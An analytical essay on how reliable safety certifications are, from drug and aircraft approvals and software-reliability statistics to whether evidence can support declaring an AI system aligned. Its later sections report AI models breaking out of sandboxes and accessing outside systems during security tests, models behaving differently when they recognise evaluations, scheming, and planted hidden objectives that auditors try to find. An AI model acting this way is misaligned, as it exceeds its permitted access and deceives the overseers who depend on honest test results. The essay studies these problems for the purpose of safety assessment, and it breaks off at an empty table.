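The certifier is equally careful in all three rows. Its certificate always divides the odds that a product is unsafe by 9.5 (*s* divided by *f*), but in the last row those odds were much higher before certification.

Now run the calculation backwards. Suppose all we know about a certifier is that 1.2% of its past certificates were wrong. Three very different certifiers could have that record, and they would do very differently if they moved to a new field in which half the products were unsafe:

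| Safe products in the old field | Unsafe products that pass | Wrong certificates in the old field | Wrong certificates in the new field |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 98% | 54% | 1.2% | 36% |
| 90% | 10% | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

So a good record may reflect good applicants rather than a rigorous test. It doesn't reveal *f*, and we can't apply it to a field where *p* is unknown. This matters for the best records we have, those of drugs and aircraft. Drug companies abandon most of their candidates before applying for approval, and aircraft manufacturers spend far more time on a design than regulators do. Both practices probably make *p* high, so the failure rate would be low even if the regulators' own checks caught little.

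An examiner could measure *f* by submitting products already known to be unsafe and counting how many pass. Occasionally, a product refused in one country is sold in others and its harms become known there, as happened with thalidomide, which the FDA had refused. Even a well-measured *f* may not apply to other kinds of products, because the success of a test at catching bad drugs is little evidence of how well a different test catches bad software.

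### When nothing has failed yet

Many new products have no failures on record simply because they have hardly any record. Statisticians have two simple rules for this situation.

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next trial will fail. After *r* failures in *n* trials, the estimate is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The rule assumes that every failure rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely before the first trial.

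The rule of three gives an upper limit on a risk instead of a best guess. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication. If the complication hasn't occurred in *n* operations, the 95% upper limit on its risk is about 3/*n*, when *n* is more than 30. The limit is 3/*n* because, if the true risk is *x*, the chance of *n* operations without the complication is (1 − *x*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which drops to 5% when *x* is about 3/*n*.

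| Trials, all without failure (*n*) | Chance that the next one fails (rule of succession) | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | No limit |
| 10 | 8.3% | 26% (exact, since *n* is too small for the rule of three) |
| 222 | 0.45% | 1.4% |
| 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million |

Three of the 222 new American drugs that Downing and colleagues followed were withdrawn for safety reasons, so the rule of succession gives the next new drug a 4/224, or 1.8%, chance of a safety withdrawal.

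The unit of count matters in the last row. Ten million safe flights by one type of aircraft are the record of a single type certificate, so for the next type *n* is only 1, which gives a one in three chance of failure. That is far too high for an ordinary jetliner, because the rule leaves out everything else we know about jetliners. For a product with no close relatives, we may have little other evidence.

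When the record is short, the estimated chance of failure depends heavily on the prior, which is a set of beliefs, held before seeing the evidence, about how likely each possible failure rate is. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that different priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting advice. After ten trials without a failure, the rule of succession puts the chance that the next trial fails at 8.3%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts it at 4.5%. The paper recommends putting everything one knows into the prior instead of reporting a cautious upper limit.

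*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also warns that adding cautious limits together can overstate the total risk. If a machine has ten essential parts and each has passed 300 trials, the rule of three puts each part's limit at 1%, and adding these gives the machine a limit of about 10%. But if every part failed 1% of the time, those 3,000 trials would have produced about 30 failures on average. They produced none, so the proper limit for the whole machine is still about 1%.

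### Track records of earlier products

Manufacturers often ask to be trusted because of their earlier products. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, tested how much confidence such a record justifies. They imagined three earlier products from the same family, each of which had handled ten million demands (occasions when it had to work) without a failure. Under most of the priors they tried, the chance that a fourth product would do the same was only about 75%. The exceptions were priors that already represented very high confidence.

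The thirty million flawless demands came from only three products, which is a small sample. Littlewood and Wright conjectured that after *n* flawless products, the chance that the next one is also flawless approaches *n*/(*n* + 1) as the records get longer. If so, it would take 99 flawless products to reach 99%. A product's own record was much stronger evidence. Once the fourth product had itself survived ten million demands, its chance of surviving ten million more was above 90% under every prior.

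In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) likewise found that the number of earlier products seems to matter more than how long each has run. Their most useful results needed about 50 products, more than most companies have. The products also have to be very similar, ideally with the same team, tools and working conditions.

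In one example, a company and its regulator are discussing whether at least 90% of the products from a development process are free of faults. The company starts with 5% doubt about this and the regulator with 10%. After 50 products with clean records, their doubts fall to 0.05% and 0.12%. But they fall this far only because both had agreed that fewer than 1% of products could be faulty and still show a clean record. If the regulator thinks that share could be as high as 9.8%, its doubt rises slightly, from 10% to 11%.

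That disputed share is (1 − *p*)*f* in the symbols used above. If faulty products can easily go unnoticed, 50 clean records are not much evidence of a good process.

### The least favourable prior

Engineers can rarely defend a complete prior for new software. A group at City, University of London, including Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini and Xingyu Zhao, developed conservative Bayesian inference, which doesn't require a complete prior. The assessor states only the beliefs they can support, then finds, among all the priors that fit those beliefs, the one that makes the product look worst given the test results.

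Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, give a simple example. An assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the safety software in a car model has no dangerous faults, but won't guess how often it would fail if it has some. The whole fleet then runs for a year without a failure, and the assessor wants to know the chance of a second failure-free year.

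Let *u* be the chance that faulty software would get the fleet through a year without failing. The chance of one clean year is 0.5 + 0.5*u*, and the chance of two is 0.5 + 0.5*u*². Dividing the chance of two by the chance of one gives the chance of a second clean year after the first:

(1 + *u*²) / (1 + *u*)

If *u* is 0, faulty software would already have failed, so the clean year proves that the software is sound and the chance of another clean year is 100%. If *u* is 1, the faults never cause a failure, and the chance is again 100%. The chance is lowest, at 83%, when *u* is 0.41, so the assessor can claim at least 83% whatever the value of *u*. This minimum drops to about 60% for the next ten years, and to the original 50% over a very long period.

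A prior that looks pessimistic can be much less cautious than this. Suppose the assessor had assumed that faulty software was equally likely to have any failure rate between 0 and 100% per demand, an average of 50%. If the fleet's software meets 100 demands a year, the chance of a second clean year is then 99.5%. Under this prior, a single clean year practically rules out faults, because about 99% of faulty software would have failed during that year. The prior gives too little weight to the dangerous possibility, which is software that fails just rarely enough to survive the test.

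Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, asked what follows from a more familiar kind of statement. An expert says the software fails on no more than a share *y* of demands and admits a chance *x* of being wrong. Before any testing, the worst case is that the software fails at exactly the rate *y* if the expert is right, and every time if the expert is wrong. The overall chance of failure is then:

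*y*(1 − *x*) + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*

An expert who is 99% sure that software fails at most once in 2,000 demands can therefore promise only a worst case of about one failure in 95 demands. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 1% doubt. Testing quickly lowers the worst case, to about one in 1,750 after 50 demands without a failure. But it can never fall below one in 2,000, however long the software runs, unless the expert also makes a claim about lower failure rates.

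These guarantees hold only for the claim the assessor examined. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior that is cautious for one claim may not be for another. They also note that small departures from the usual assumption that trials are independent can change the results significantly. Poor records can also mislead assessors. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), the same researchers studied logs from self-driving cars that count a monitor's failures but don't separate false alarms from missed dangers. They found that even an assessor who tries to use such logs cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

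### When the argument may be wrong

In Bishop and colleagues' formula, a small doubt about a claim matters more than the claim itself. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply similar reasoning to scientific arguments that a catastrophe is very unlikely. Let *q* be the chance that the argument is flawed, *c* the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and *d* the chance of it if the argument is flawed. Then:

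Chance of catastrophe = (1 − *q*)*c* + *qd*

A safety report can give only *c*, the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose it puts this at one in a billion, but we think the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe would have a one in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The total risk is then just over one in a million, 1,000 times the report's figure. If the report had claimed one in a trillion, the total would have been only 0.1% lower. So when a certificate claims one in a billion, the risk we should assign is little more than the chance that its reasoning is flawed multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is.

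The 737 MAX gives a rough idea of how large this term is in aviation. Its certification depended on a false assumption about pilots, and it had about three fatal crashes per million flights. If two in 50 jetliner types have a design flaw that serious, those flaws alone would add about one fatal crash per eight million flights for an average new type. That is far above the rate of one per billion flight hours that the rules allow for a single kind of failure.

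To gauge how often scientific arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues start with retractions. Journals had retracted about 0.006% of papers in a large medical database, but one model estimated that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal's papers got as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Most retractions were for honest mistakes. Ord and colleagues also cite a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, and hospital studies that imply dosing errors in 1% to 2% of cases.

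These figures measure different things. Most of the statistical errors were rounding or copying mistakes, which seldom overturn a conclusion, while many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in a careful argument is only a guess, though it seems reasonable.

Some of their historical cases involve flaws in the model or the theory, which checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it from within.

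### A flawed argument with a true conclusion

One objection is that a flawed argument may still reach the right answer, as Ord and colleagues' own best example shows. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York state, physicists considered whether it might create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. An analysis central to the safety report put the risk below two in a billion per year, partly because cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the stars.

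Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in this reasoning after the collider had been running for five years. Even if such disasters were common in the universe, anyone alive to ask about them would be living on a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, they calculated an upper limit on the risk of one in a trillion per year, about 2,000 times lower than the old limit. The original argument was flawed, but its conclusion that the collider was safe held up.

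The formula allows for this, since *d* can be very small. The dispute is over how small a value anyone can justifiably assume. For the newer Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, Ord and colleagues considered a hypothetical limit of 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive and a one in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed, *d* would have to be below 0.15% to meet that limit. They thought nobody should assume a figure that low without further argument.

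That seems too strict for the colliders, since nobody had good reason to expect a disaster. It is more persuasive for aircraft and medicines, which can kill people in many well-known ways. When the argument for an aircraft's safety fails, we are left with the ordinary dangers of an untested machine.

If a reported risk is one in a billion, a flaw in the argument behind it could mean that the true risk is much higher, but the true risk can be lower by at most one in a billion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes an extreme case, in which a physicist put the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning is vastly greater than that.

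A second argument can reduce the doubt. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But the gain largely disappears if both rely on the same belief, as the tests on the first 737's fuselage did.

### Which past cases to use

Each of these calculations depends on a reference class, and the same product can belong to several. Many philosophers consider this a fatal problem for the view that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that rival views face versions of it, including the view that probabilities are personal degrees of belief. So calling an estimate a personal judgement doesn't avoid the problem of choosing a reference class.

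A new cancer drug with accelerated approval in the United States can be counted among all new drugs, which had a safety withdrawal rate of 1.4% in one American count, or among cancer drugs approved this way, which had a rate of 3.8%. It also belongs to narrower classes, such as drugs from the same company or drugs that act on the same protein. None of these classes is uniquely right for estimating the chance that the drug will be withdrawn for safety reasons.

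The usual reply is that some reference classes predict better than others, and people can test which ones do. A forecaster could use each class to predict withdrawals among several hundred drugs, then compare the predictions with what happened. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that making many predictions at once helps, because statistical tools can then reduce the problem efficiently, although they can't solve it for a single case.

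Forecasters can also combine classes. The 3.8% is based on only two withdrawals among 52 drugs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 13%. Counting the wider class's 1.4% as if it came from another 100 drugs gives a combined estimate of 2.2%. The figure of 100 is a judgement about how similar the two classes are. With enough drugs, a forecaster could check whether that weighting predicts well, but the first product of a new kind has no series of past predictions to check.

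### What a mistake would cost

Whether a failure rate is acceptable depends on what happens when a certificate is wrong. Let *r* be the chance that it is wrong, *B* the benefit if it is right and *L* the loss if it is wrong. Relying on the certificate does more good than harm on average when (1 − *r*)*B* is greater than *rL*, or equivalently when *r* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*).

Suppose a good drug would save 1,000 lives a year for 20 years, or 20,000 in all. A bad one would kill 1,000 people a year until the regulator noticed and withdrew it after four years, for a total of 4,000 deaths. With a false assurance rate of 1%, approving the drug saves 19,800 lives on average and causes 40 deaths. Now suppose an irreversible act has the same possible benefit but would kill ten million people if its certificate were wrong. At the same 1% rate, it would cause 100,000 expected deaths, about five times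 the expected lives saved. The act would be worth the risk only if the false assurance rate were below 0.2%, or below about three in a million if 6.5 billion lives were at stake.

Being able to withdraw an approval makes most of the difference because it limits the damage. But this works only if someone notices the harm, which took decades with the drug DES, and it can't help patients who have already died.

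More testing also does much more good before an irreversible act. If another year of tests would catch half the wrong certificates, about 1,000 people would die because of the delay in either example. On average, the tests would save only 20 lives for the drug, but 50,000 for the irreversible act.

Reasoning like this can seem to forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a large enough disaster, a problem known as Pascal's mugging. Ord and colleagues reply that when an act, such as dropping a pencil, has no plausible way to cause a catastrophe, not doing it seems just as likely to cause one, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that the objection is largely irrelevant to AI, because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. A 1% false assurance rate is not tiny either. If a hundred independent irreversible acts each had a 1% chance of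 a wrong certificate, the chance of at least one wrong certificate would be 63%.

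## Whether the record carries over to a declaration that an AI system is aligned

Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, have not declared that any of their systems is aligned, meaning that it reliably has the aims and limits its makers intended. They make more modest statements about risk. A future declaration would probably depend on the same kinds of evidence that they use now:

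- behavioural tests, in which researchers put a system in invented situations and score what it does
- interpretability, the study of a system's internal workings
- audits, in which people search a system for hidden faults
- safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use

### What developers claim today

In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the argument behind its recent ratings. One of the report's eight main claims is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, so Anthropic accepts that its models are misaligned in some ways. The report also claims that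 safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model misbehaved. A model that is too weak or too closely watched to do great harm can therefore receive a low rating without being aligned.

The report's closest statement to a declaration of alignment is that severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four weaker arguments support this. Experience with earlier models and the results of the alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely", while experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of the model's actual training each make it "somewhat unlikely".

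Several weak arguments can justify a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a model is misaligned, and each argument cuts the odds to a third of what they were. Four independent arguments would leave a 1.2% chance of misalignment. If all four depended on the same mistaken belief, they would count as only one argument, and the chance would be 25%.

In April 2026, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* for an earlier model. Three days later, it clarified that some of the conclusions applied only to failures like those already seen, "not all future alignment risks".

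In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any of the most advanced reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) could continue. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before staff could use a new model and another before release.

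According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024), a safety case has to show that a system is safe enough, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk. It doesn't have to show that the system is aligned. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer could use: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would prevent one, the system is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. Only the trustworthiness argument amounts to a declaration of alignment. Inability and control are easier to demonstrate today, but they become harder to rely on as systems grow more capable.

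### Why the record might carry over

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI is a tool people can keep under control, as they have with electricity and the internet. They expect people to adopt it slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous, partly because regulators such as the FDA demand evidence. Their example is the self-driving car. Over more than two decades, developers repeatedly tested the cars in somewhat more realistic conditions, collected data and improved the technology, and safety limited how big each step could be.

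If powerful AI spreads in this way, nobody will have to risk much on a single declaration, because each wider use will follow a narrower one that went well. Downer thinks airliners became reliable in much the same way, through small changes to designs with long service records.

Something like this already happens with AI models. Anthropic assessed at least six new models between April and November 2026, several of them upgrades of the previous model. It made Fable 5.2, a version of Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, available to all users (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so any common fault should come to light quickly. Developers also correct faults. Help Net Security reports a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39%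 of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

Outside reviewers sometimes correct developers. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR said Anthropic's August report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 days later, it still judged that it had not met its own threshold for such acceleration. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The dispute concerned the pace of research, not alignment, but it shows that an outside group can see a developer's internal data and publicly contradict the developer.

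In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objected to Anthropic's judgement at the release that it had not met the threshold, but tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment was low. He thinks Anthropic's ratings are ultimately based on impressions of the data and that most of the resulting decisions have been good.

### Ratings that depend on earlier ratings

Anthropic has also changed its own alignment rating. In June 2026, it rated the risk from Mythos 5 as "very low" and corrected a summary that had mistakenly said "low" (Anthropic, 2026). By September it had raised the rating to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. This resembles a new warning on a drug label. Anthropic found something it had missed and said so, but the June rating had given too much reassurance to anyone who relied on it.

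Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argued partly by comparison with Fable 5, whose risk the company had rated as very low, and reported that Opus 5 showed no new worrying properties. A few weeks later, the Fable 5 rating no longer stood. Medical device clearance, which can also rest on comparison with an earlier product, has the same weakness.

A newer model can also be worse than its predecessor in some respects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did better than Opus 5 in extended conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations.

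Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool whose test results misled people. The health software company Epic made it to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and it seemed accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Its predictions were based partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Hospitals could discover the problem because they soon learned which patients had sepsis. But a fault in an AI system's aims might cause no visible errors until the system had an opportunity to act on those aims.

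Slow adoption in hospitals also does little to protect against what happens inside AI companies. In its August report, Anthropic treats catastrophic harm from customers' use of its models as less likely than harm from its own use of them. No outside regulator has to approve that internal use first.

### Choosing what to count

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did), had missed it, and staff found it while gathering material for METR. Anthropic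 then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, which looks as good as the record of the safest airlines. The rate was much higher when the UK government's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access deliberately turned on and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five.

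Both figures can be right. Anthropic's first scan flagged only about 2% of the 481 million transcripts for possible internet access, so in nearly all of them the model probably had no way to break into anything outside. Including those transcripts lowers the rate of break-ins, much as counting parked hours would lower an aircraft's accident rate. The institute's 43 runs came from one unusual challenge, so they don't show how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. But someone deciding whether to believe a declaration of alignment needs to know how a system behaves when it could do serious harm, and millions of everyday conversations provide little evidence about that.

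The record is very short if we count models instead of transcripts. If six models have caused no catastrophe, the rule of succession gives the next one a one in eight chance of causing one. This estimate is as crude as it was for jetliners, but it shows that six models without a catastrophe are weak evidence of safety by themselves. Each model also has little time in service before the next is released. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1, whereas the first new safety notice for an American drug typically came 4.2 years after approval.

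### Tests that a system can recognise

An AI system may be able to tell that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas an aircraft wing bends the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. In Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean until investigators exposed his doping. If a new training method makes a system misbehave less in tests, the system may have become more honest, or it may have become better at deception or at judging when it would be caught.

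Karnofsky contrasts this with car safety, where a crash test gives a fairly good idea of what will happen in a real crash. Car tests can still mislead, as when Volkswagen programmed some engines to turn on their full emissions controls only in laboratory tests. On the road, those engines emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught the company partly by testing cars on real roads. The equivalent test for an AI system would be to give it a real opportunity to take control from people, which nobody could do safely.

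Current models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs that such a suspicion had influenced the model's behavior. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models (cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). But the company gave little indication of whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

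How much a model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test matters more than how often it recognises one. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it identifies as tests and in 10% of the others. If it recognises 90% of the tests, researchers will measure misbehaviour in 1.9% of cases, when the true rate in ordinary use might be 10%. If the model behaves the same either way, recognising tests doesn't bias the measurement.

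Developers can't easily train a model to stop suspecting that it is being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research describes a project that trained models not to scheme, that is, not to covertly pursue their own aims. Researchers removed every training example that mentioned being tested, but the models still mentioned testing more often as training went on. Scheming in tests fell from over 10% to under 1%, though some of that improvement may have come from the models getting better at recognizing tests.

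*where we are on evaluation awareness* gives an example of how this weakens reviewers' confidence. The reviewers were asked whether they agreed that another model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not hide misaligned goals. They answered "Uncertain", noting that artificial temptations reveal less when a model can recognise them.

A good test score can be misleading even if the system doesn't recognise that it is being tested. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour, which improved their scores on that test but not their results on separate audits. Other training, such as practice in advising people on ethical dilemmas, carried over better to very different situations. So a developer can easily improve a score without improving the model much, but auditors who use different tests have a good chance of noticing.

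Interpretability may also help. Karnofsky thinks it would be much harder for a system to make its internal workings misleading than to behave deceptively. Anthropic got its 43% figure by looking inside the model, so researchers can already detect some of what behaviour alone would not reveal.

### How often auditors miss a planted fault

AI researchers can directly measure *f*, the chance that an unsafe product passes, by training a model to have a fault and asking auditors to look for it. Aviation regulators lack this advantage because nobody builds a dangerous airliner to find out whether the FAA would certify it.

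In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high ratings from the automated scorers used in training, even by exploiting the scorers' known errors. Four teams who didn't know this then investigated the model, and three found the objective. Those three could talk to the model and examine its internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only talk to it.

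One miss in four attempts suggests that *f* is about 25%, but with so few attempts it could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 81%. All four teams also examined the same model with the same fault. The more useful result is probably that the team with the least access failed, since outside auditors often have less access than a developer's own staff.

Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) used a much wider range of faults in *AuditBench*. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to confess when asked. An automated investigator examined each model, and its success varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour, so even one investigator has no single *f*. Some tools that worked well by themselves did not help when the investigator used them.

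It is hard to say whether these results make audits look better or worse than they are. Auditors in these experiments have good reason to expect a fault, and in real life they might stop looking sooner. But the experimenters hid the faults on purpose, and accidental faults might be easier to find. Neither kind of experiment tests a system much more capable than its auditors. The experiments with faulty models also can't show how often auditors would judge a sound model to be faulty.

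Even if we knew how often audits miss misalignment, we would also need to know how common misalignment was beforehand to estimate how many of the models that pass are misaligned. Suppose auditors miss 25% of misaligned models and pass 95% of aligned ones. If 90% of the models they examine are aligned, 2.8% of those that pass will be misaligned. That share rises to 21% if only half are aligned, and to 51% if only a fifth are. Nobody knows which of these starting proportions is closest to the truth for future systems.

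### When safeguards share a weakness

Developers don't expect any single method to be perfect, so they combine several. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safeguard that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the risk stays at 10%, which is worse than the single safeguard's 1%.

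As with an aircraft's backup pumps, a modest overlap between the safeguards' failures removes most of the benefit of having several. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures disable all ten, the chance of losing them all is about 1%, no better than with the one good safeguard.

Dung and Mai examined seven methods for aligning AI systems and seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in ability or deception that appears early in training. Three of the methods are the easiest to add to today's training: learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger system. All three seem vulnerable to the same five conditions.

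Other combinations look better. Debate has two AI systems argue in front of a judge, while representation engineering changes a system's internal representations of ideas such as honesty. The only clear weakness they would share is that both could fail if what a system learned in alignment training carried over badly to new situations. Nobody yet knows whether developers can combine the two methods in practice.

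Dung and Mai stress that their comparison is a set of judgements. No experiment measured how often these methods fail together, and two methods can be vulnerable to the same condition without failing on the same occasion. The comparison also leaves out monitoring and safety tests, which provide some of the protection developers rely on.

Still, the same problem could affect the evidence for a declaration. If a model recognised tests and behaved better in them, its alignment assessment would be too favourable. Its predecessors' records might be too favourable for the same reason, so this one problem could weaken two of the four arguments in Anthropic's August report. Examining the model's internal workings is valuable largely because it might not fail in the same way.

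### What a safety case adds

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who specialise in safety cases at the University of York, think AI developers use the term but have adopted little of the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they note that engineers normally start a safety case early in development and maintain it until the product is retired. The engineers identify hazards, change the design to remove or reduce them, and record the risks that remain.

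Most safety cases for AI have started with a finished system in which the developer can't find a serious problem. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not merely because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. In one published AI example, the developer would use only test evidence to support the claim that a system poses no new risk of cyberattack, without explaining why that evidence is enough.

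OpenAI's September guidelines partly answer this criticism, because they apply before training continues and cover investigations of misalignment incidents. The guidelines came after much of the work that Feakins and colleagues criticise.

Documenting design decisions reveals less about an AI system than about an aircraft. An aircraft engineer chooses a part for a known purpose and can usually explain how it works. AI developers choose the training data and the rewards, but nobody can fully trace how the system's aims emerge from training. A developer can therefore document careful decisions at every stage and still not know what those decisions produced.

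### When the first failure may be the last

The main objection to relying on experience comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides AI development into two periods. Before a system is powerful enough to kill everyone, researchers can test it, make mistakes and try again. Afterwards, a system with the wrong aims could prevent them from correcting it. So methods that researchers could test only in the earlier period have to work in the later one.

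Yudkowsky and Soares imagine testing a co-worker, Bob, as the mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of a country. If Bob behaves well while the townspeople can still remove him, that is weak evidence about what he would do with an army. Researchers could try to convince an AI system that it had real power and see what it did. But a system that is fooled is less capable than one that can recognise a real opportunity, so the result may not apply to the more capable system.

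They accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first attempt, but only with a deep understanding of their work, which they think AI researchers lack. Even a successful theory can fail in new conditions. Newton's laws made excellent predictions for centuries, but they would be badly wrong for a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. One of the few signs of this problem was a small discrepancy between Mercury's predicted and observed orbits.

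Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, gave perhaps the best reply in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that people must get alignment right on the first attempt that really matters, but argued that they can still learn from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers can study deception in weaker systems, find out which methods detect it, and improve them. In the hacking incidents of 2026, for example, models broke into outside systems, nobody reported a catastrophe, and the developers tightened their controls.

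This reply is stronger if each system is only slightly more capable than the last and faults tend to appear early, because earlier failures are then good evidence about the next system. Those failures may be of little use if abilities jump, or if a system behaves well until it can no longer be stopped. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation the possibility that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale."

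Yudkowsky and Soares's argument supports the view that success with weaker systems may leave *f* almost unknown for stronger ones, and that a mistake could be impossible to undo. It doesn't show that a declaration of alignment would be false, because an untested design can turn out to be sound, as the Airbus A320 did.

### Comparing present and future systems

Independence is a weak point of AI risk assessment today. Anthropic wrote its August report itself and included a review by Claude, the model family whose risk the report assessed. When METR studied research at Anthropic, the company redacted from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up their work.

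Developers have begun to give outside assessors more access. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce would work on its premises, with rules on conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI has also supported California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public bodies to evaluate models before release. These steps are useful, but the Gujarat experiment went further, with random assignment, payment from a central fund and rechecks by a separate team.

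Time pressure is considerable, although the evidence that deadlines make drug approvals less safe is disputed. Developers have shown they can slow down. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model accessed outside systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October. Both pauses lasted two weeks or less.

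| Condition | Present models | Far more capable systems |
|---|---|---|
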